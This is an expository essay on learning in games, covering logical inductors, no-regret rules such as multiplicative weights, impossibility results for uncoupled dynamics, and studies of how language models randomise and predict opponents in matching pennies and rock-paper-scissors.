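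A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a program can generate in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary program can produce such prices. It simulates the trading strategies and searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain at most a tiny amount. The orders must depend continuously on the prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

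Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents. If a simple rule generates a list of programs that all halt, the price of "program n halts" on day n tends to $1, even if the programs take far longer than n steps to finish. If instead none of the programs halts but the axioms cannot prove this, the price of "program n halts" may stay above zero, but the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero for every computable function f. This is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem because the inductor never has to give a final answer about an arbitrary program.

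Sentences in logic can also refer to themselves, much as programs can by Kleene's theorem. For each day n, there is a sentence stating that its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing, so every possible price is wrong by at least 20 cents.

The price of these sentences nevertheless tends to 80 cents. If it were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days and make at least 21 cents a share. If it were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, he could sell and keep the whole price. He would still like to buy just below 80 cents and sell just above it, but his orders cannot switch abruptly at exactly 80. The algorithm can set prices so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side they are on. The share of these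 sentences that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 per cent, so the price resembles a calibrated forecast.

These guarantees apply only as the number of days grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues give only poor bounds on how long prices take to settle, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". A player who needs a forecast on day 1,000 cannot know whether the price has settled by then, and the price doesn't determine what he should do.

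In repeated matching pennies, an opponent can run the same inductor as the player and do the opposite of what it forecasts, like the program D in the first section. The price of "the opponent shows heads" then tends to 50 cents, but a player who best-responds to that price still loses every round. If he instead smooths his response and randomizes with a private coin, his average loss tends to zero.

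## Learning algorithms that adjust without predicting the opponent

A player can also shift towards the actions that have scored better so far, without forecasting the opponent's moves. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the score the best single action would have earned if played in every past round, minus the player's actual score. Suppose player 2 shows heads in 60 of 100 rounds of matching pennies, and player 1, who wants to match, wins 45 of them. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, always showing heads would have scored 60, so player 1's regret is 15, or 0.15 per round.

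A no-regret rule brings average regret close to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Such a rule must randomize, because an opponent can run a deterministic rule in advance, as the program D did in the first section, and win every round. The player would have matched at least half of the opponent's choices by always playing whichever side the opponent chose more often, so the player's average regret is at least 1/2.

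### Multiplicative weights

The best-known no-regret rule gives each action a weight, which starts at 1. In each round, the player chooses an action with probability proportional to its weight. After seeing the opponent's action, he multiplies each weight by e^(ηu), where u is the payoff that action earned or would have earned, and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. He needs to know only his own payoffs and the opponent's latest action.

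If there are n actions, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the rule guarantees that

average regret ≤ ln n/(ηT) + η/8.

The proof bounds the sum of the weights from below and above. If the best fixed action would have earned G in total, its weight ends at e^(ηG), so the sum is at least e^(ηG). In a round where the player's expected payoff is m, the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(ηm + η²/8). The sum starts at n, so if M is the player's total expected payoff over all T rounds, ηG is at most ln n + ηM + η²T/8. Dividing by ηT gives the bound.

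With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best choice of η is about 0.0235, which gives a bound of about 0.006. In matching pennies, either always playing heads or always playing tails would have won at least 5,000 rounds, so the player can expect to win at least 4,941, whereas a player who best-responds to a computable forecast can lose all 10,000. The guarantee holds even if the opponent has read the player's program and calculates the exact probabilities before every round, provided the player's random coin flips are private.

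If both players use the rule in a zero-sum game, their average strategies nearly form an equilibrium. Let v be player 1's average payoff. None of his actions would earn more than v + 0.006 against player 2's average strategy, because otherwise his regret would be too large. By the same argument for player 2, player 1's average strategy earns at least v − 0.006 whatever player 2 does. So if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 0.012 by switching. This calculation assumes that each player updates using the other's probabilities. If they see only each other's actions, chance adds a further small error.

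In other games, low regret guarantees less. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that play has no regret exactly when the frequencies of the players' combinations of actions form a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is weaker than the correlated equilibrium of the last section, because each player must decide whether to obey the mediator before hearing the recommendation.

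### Averages that settle and strategies that cycle

The guarantee concerns averages, and the players' current strategies can behave differently. Suppose in a game of matching pennies, player 1 starts by showing heads with probability 0.6 and player 2 with probability 0.5, and each updates on the other's probabilities. Player 2 wants the pennies to differ, so she shifts towards tails. Player 1 follows her, she turns back towards heads, and he follows her again.

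With η = 0.0235, the players' probabilities of showing heads cycle about 18 times in 10,000 rounds. Both swing between about 0.4 and 0.6 at first and between about 0.31 and 0.69 by the end, so the players are moving away from equilibrium. Yet each player's average probability over the 10,000 rounds is within 0.003 of 1/2. Player 1's odds of showing heads rise while player 2 favours heads and fall while she favours tails. His odds end fairly close to where they started, so her deviations towards heads and towards tails must nearly cancel.

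This is typical. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) surveys work showing that the averages can converge while the strategies diverge, cycle or behave chaotically.

Small changes to the rule can stop the cycling in zero-sum games. An optimistic version counts the latest round twice when it sets the next probabilities, then drops the extra copy. This amounts to a crude forecast that the next round will resemble the last. In the example above, with η raised to 0.5, the optimistic version brings both players' probabilities to within half a percentage point of 1/2 after 100 rounds. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, finds the payoffs there, and uses them for the real step from the old point. With both methods the current strategies converge, so the players no longer have to average their past strategies to find the equilibrium.

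### Rules that ignore the opponent's payoffs

All the rules so far are uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustments may depend on his own payoffs and on everyone's strategies but not on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. They treat time as continuous and require small departures from equilibrium to die out at a steady rate.

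One of their proofs uses three players in a ring, with two actions each. Each player wants to choose differently from the next, and in the only equilibrium they all choose each action with probability 1/2. Suppose players 2 and 3 do so, while player 1 chooses his first action with probability 0.51. To reach equilibrium, he has to return to 1/2. But if one of player 3's payoffs were about 1.04 instead of 1, then 0.51 would be player 1's equilibrium probability, and a convergent rule would have to leave him there. An uncoupled rule adjusts player 1 without using player 3's payoffs, so it also leaves him at 0.51 in the original game.

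The same is true of the other two players. None of the three corrects a deviation that is his alone, so a small region of starting points around the equilibrium initially keeps its volume as the players adjust. If all those points were converging, the region would have to shrink.

The theorem assumes nothing about rationality. If players know each other's strategies and their own payoffs, and each plays a best response, they are in equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses only this information, which is not enough to bring players to equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because each player's payoffs determine the other's.

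### Random search with a short memory

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a simple rule that uses random moves to lead players to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A player repeats his action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and his own action is a best response to the others'. Otherwise he picks an action at random. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who follow this rule settle on a pure equilibrium after 10 rounds on average.

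The rule needs to remember two rounds. A player who remembers only one and is already making a best response has to stay where he is, because the current combination could be the only equilibrium, depending on the opponent's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell give a game with three actions per player in which play that starts outside the one pure equilibrium therefore never reaches it. Outside that equilibrium, only one player at a time wants to move, and when either player reaches his equilibrium action, the other has no reason to change his own. With two rounds of memory, the players keep moving until a combination has occurred twice in a row.

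Randomness lets the players search without knowing each other's payoffs. From any position they have some chance of landing on an equilibrium, so they cannot be trapped in a cycle. Each player then checks only whether he is satisfied with his own strategy, and the search restarts if any player is not.

To find a mixed equilibrium, the players search for a block of K rounds instead of a single combination of actions. When they play the same block twice in a row, each player checks whether his frequencies in it are nearly a best response to the others'. If every player's check succeeds, they keep these frequencies. For two players with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, K = 40 is enough for a 0.2-Nash equilibrium. But the chance that 40 random rounds repeat the previous 40 is 4⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 10²⁴, so the method shows what is possible but is impractical.

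The players also need a memory that can record that the search is over. Suppose that player 1 in matching pennies recalls only the last R rounds, and both players showed heads in all of them. This sometimes happens by chance, and player 1 should still show heads about half the time. If player 2's payoffs instead always favoured heads, both players would show heads in the only equilibrium. Player 1 sees the same R rounds and has the same payoffs in both games, so his rule must prescribe the same behaviour in both and fails in one of them. A finite automaton avoids this because it can record that the search is over. With such a memory, the players' actual probabilities converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in every game.

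It is less clear why a player would adopt a rule of this kind. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, considers the following game between Rowena, who chooses the row, and Colin. Rowena's payoff is listed first.

| | Colin: a | Colin: b |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: b | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena: c | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Rowena does better with b whatever Colin does, so the only equilibrium is (b, b), and she gets 13. If her payoffs from c were 17 and 14, c would always be better, and the equilibrium would be (c, a). Colin's rule is uncoupled, meaning it does not depend on her payoffs, so she can act as though she had the second set and wait for him to settle on a. She then gets 15. Schipper proves that if an uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in all finite games, not every player has an incentive to adopt it when the others use it.

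### Games in which no deterministic rule works

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that in some games, knowing each other's payoffs is not enough for players to converge to equilibrium. They consider any deterministic rule that moves the players continuously from their current mixed strategies to the next ones and never moves them away from an equilibrium. Such a rule converges in their sense if some continuous quantity always falls until the players reach an equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

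In one two-player game with three actions each, the equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategy pairs. If a rule converged from every starting point, it would eventually squeeze the whole space into a thin tube around the loop. The tube has a hole through the middle, and a continuous motion of this kind cannot create a hole in a space that has none. Every rule must therefore fail to converge from some starting points.

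Loops of equilibria depend on exact coincidences between payoffs, and without them a convergent rule exists. The rule moves all players straight towards one chosen equilibrium, but this is hardly learning, because that equilibrium has to be computed first. If the rule must also leave strategies unchanged at every ε-Nash equilibrium, however, the impossibility extends to a whole range of games near the example, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The theorem does not cover random rules, so it is compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's search.

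Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore look for a computational obstacle. They require each step of a learning rule to take polynomial time, but allow exponentially many steps. No known rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in all games from all starting points. They conjecture that if one existed, every problem in PPAD, the class described in the second section, could be solved in polynomial time. They prove this for rules that move directly toward one equilibrium, but show that the usual methods of proof probably cannot settle the general conjecture.

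### Learners that can carry out any computation

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves a limit on how well an outsider can predict where two simple learners will end up. The paper studies replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, when both players have the same payoff matrix and start from the same strategy. For some payoff matrix, the players' strategies simulate a universal Turing machine. The starting strategy encodes a program and its input, and the strategies enter a certain region if and only if the program halts, so no algorithm can predict for every starting strategy whether they will enter it.

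Therefore, no program can determine, for every starting strategy, whether play will ever enter a given region. Whether play ever comes close to an equilibrium is a question of this type, although the proof does not show that this particular question is undecidable. The game is also very large. The paper's upper bound on the number of actions the game needs is about 10¹⁷, though the true number is probably far lower.

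The outsider can still calculate the players' strategies at any time by following the equations, and their average regret still tends to zero. But he cannot, in general, find out what they will eventually do without waiting to see. In the first section, prediction failed because each program tried to take account of the other. Here it fails even though neither player models the other and each rule is a single line of arithmetic.

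The result needs continuous time and exact real numbers. Andrade and colleagues show only that the ordinary rule, which moves in separate rounds, can imitate machines for any fixed number of steps. Its rounding errors relative to the continuous version grow too fast for the proof to go further. They leave open whether the ordinary rule can imitate every machine.

### A partner who also adapts

Regret compares what a player earned with what a fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. This is a weakness when the opponent adapts, because he would have moved differently against the fixed action. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) instead uses adaptive regret, which compares the player's long-run average with what she would have earned by playing the fixed action from the start, with her partner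 reacting to it.

Suppose that Alice can choose action 1 or action 2, and that Bob is one of two types. The first type gives her 2 a round until she chooses action 2, and 1 a round from then on. The second type does the same, but lowers her payoff if she chooses action 1. Her first choice therefore permanently reduces her payoff against one of the types. The best she can guarantee is an expected average of 1.5 a round, by picking one of the actions at random with equal probability and repeating it every round.

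Bob's refusal to forgive might explain the trouble, so Loftin and Oliehoek assume that Alice gets the same long-run average payoff from committing to a fixed action, whatever has happened before. Fictitious play, which best responds to the frequencies of past actions, meets this condition in games where the players' interests coincide. If Alice plays action 1 for 1,000 rounds and then commits to action 2, Bob eventually switches his own action, though he may take another 1,000 rounds to do so.

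Even against forgiving partners, no learning algorithm always succeeds. Suppose Alice earns 1 when she chooses the same one of N actions as Bob, and nothing otherwise. For every algorithm she might use, there is a forgiving Bob against whom its adaptive regret is at least about ½((N − 2)/N)², which is 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten. This Bob keeps increasing how long Alice must commit to an action before he responds, so she never finds out what an action is worth in the long run. Earlier guarantees excluded such partners by assuming a limit on how long a partner takes to respond.

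### Do language models randomise?

Language models have a built-in source of randomness because they draw each word or part of a word from a probability distribution. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster (2026) tested whether they can use it. Six current models played single rounds of uneven matching pennies in thousands of separate conversations. One version is the game from the third section, in which Row should choose the first action half the time and Column a quarter of the time. Another raises Row's largest prize further, which should leave Row's probabilities unchanged and lower Column's probability of choosing the first action to an eighth.

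When the prize was higher and the models could reason before answering, those in Row's role chose the action with the large prize in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. People did so 96 per cent of the time in a 2001 experiment. When the two prizes were equal, the models' choices split evenly, but only because Foster varied the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Gemma 4 picked the first action listed in all 1,440 replies.

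The models often worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for one action. In a sample of 68 replies that Foster read, this happened in all of those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and in all of Claude Haiku 5.5's as Column. In one reply, the model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium and continued, "But since I have to pick one". As explained in the first section, a player at a mixed equilibrium loses nothing by choosing either action for certain.

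Foster also told the models which probabilities to use, with no game or opponent, to separate choosing a mixture from carrying it out. When the two probabilities were unequal, the reasoning models almost always chose the more likely action. When the models could see their own earlier choices, most alternated between the two actions. When asked for an even split, Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each action in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, while a fair coin would do so in about 12.

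A tool that returns random numbers solved this second problem. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' frequencies and the correct probabilities. It also gives the share of decisions in which they used the tool in the two uneven versions of the game.

| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, with tool | Game decisions that used the tool | Game, with tool |
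|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly all | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (highest prize) | 12.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

With the tool, every model matched stated probabilities about as closely as chance allows. In the game, some models did not use the tool, and Nemotron used it but often chose the wrong mixture as Column. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had seen half of a model's choices could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff. Against the other two, Haiku and Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

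Training may be part of the cause. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their probabilities. Every model trained further to be a helpful assistant became more predictable in some rounds than the base models, which lack this training, ever did. The wording of the game also affects play. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that when the researchers described nearly the same matching-pennies game differently, models tended to reason about what the opponent would think they were thinking, like Holmes and Moriarty, and their choices became erratic.

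### Do they predict?

Models do much better at finding patterns in an opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, with 20 games of 300 rounds against each. Some programs followed a fixed pattern, such as playing whatever beats their opponent's last move, in 90 per cent of rounds. Others looked for patterns in their opponent's moves and countered the next move they predicted. An opponent who worked out the pattern could beat any of them.

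The strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, won more often than 411 people who faced the same programs, and beat more complex programs. To find out why, Wang and colleagues used an automated search to write short programs that imitate each kind of player. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than the best one for people, and also accounts for what other moves would have earned. These programs fit the players' choices but need not match how the players decide.

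A language model can also write a program that predicts the opponent, instead of choosing the moves itself. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes one such program, which got the best average result against a pool of opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors. It runs many pattern detectors at once, some of which look back over the opponent's last eight moves. One detector guesses how the opponent predicts the program's next move, simulates that prediction, and counters the move the opponent would play in response. This works only as long as the opponent's moves can be predicted from earlier rounds. Against a player who draws each move from a private random number, with all three equally likely, every detector wins a third of the rounds on average.
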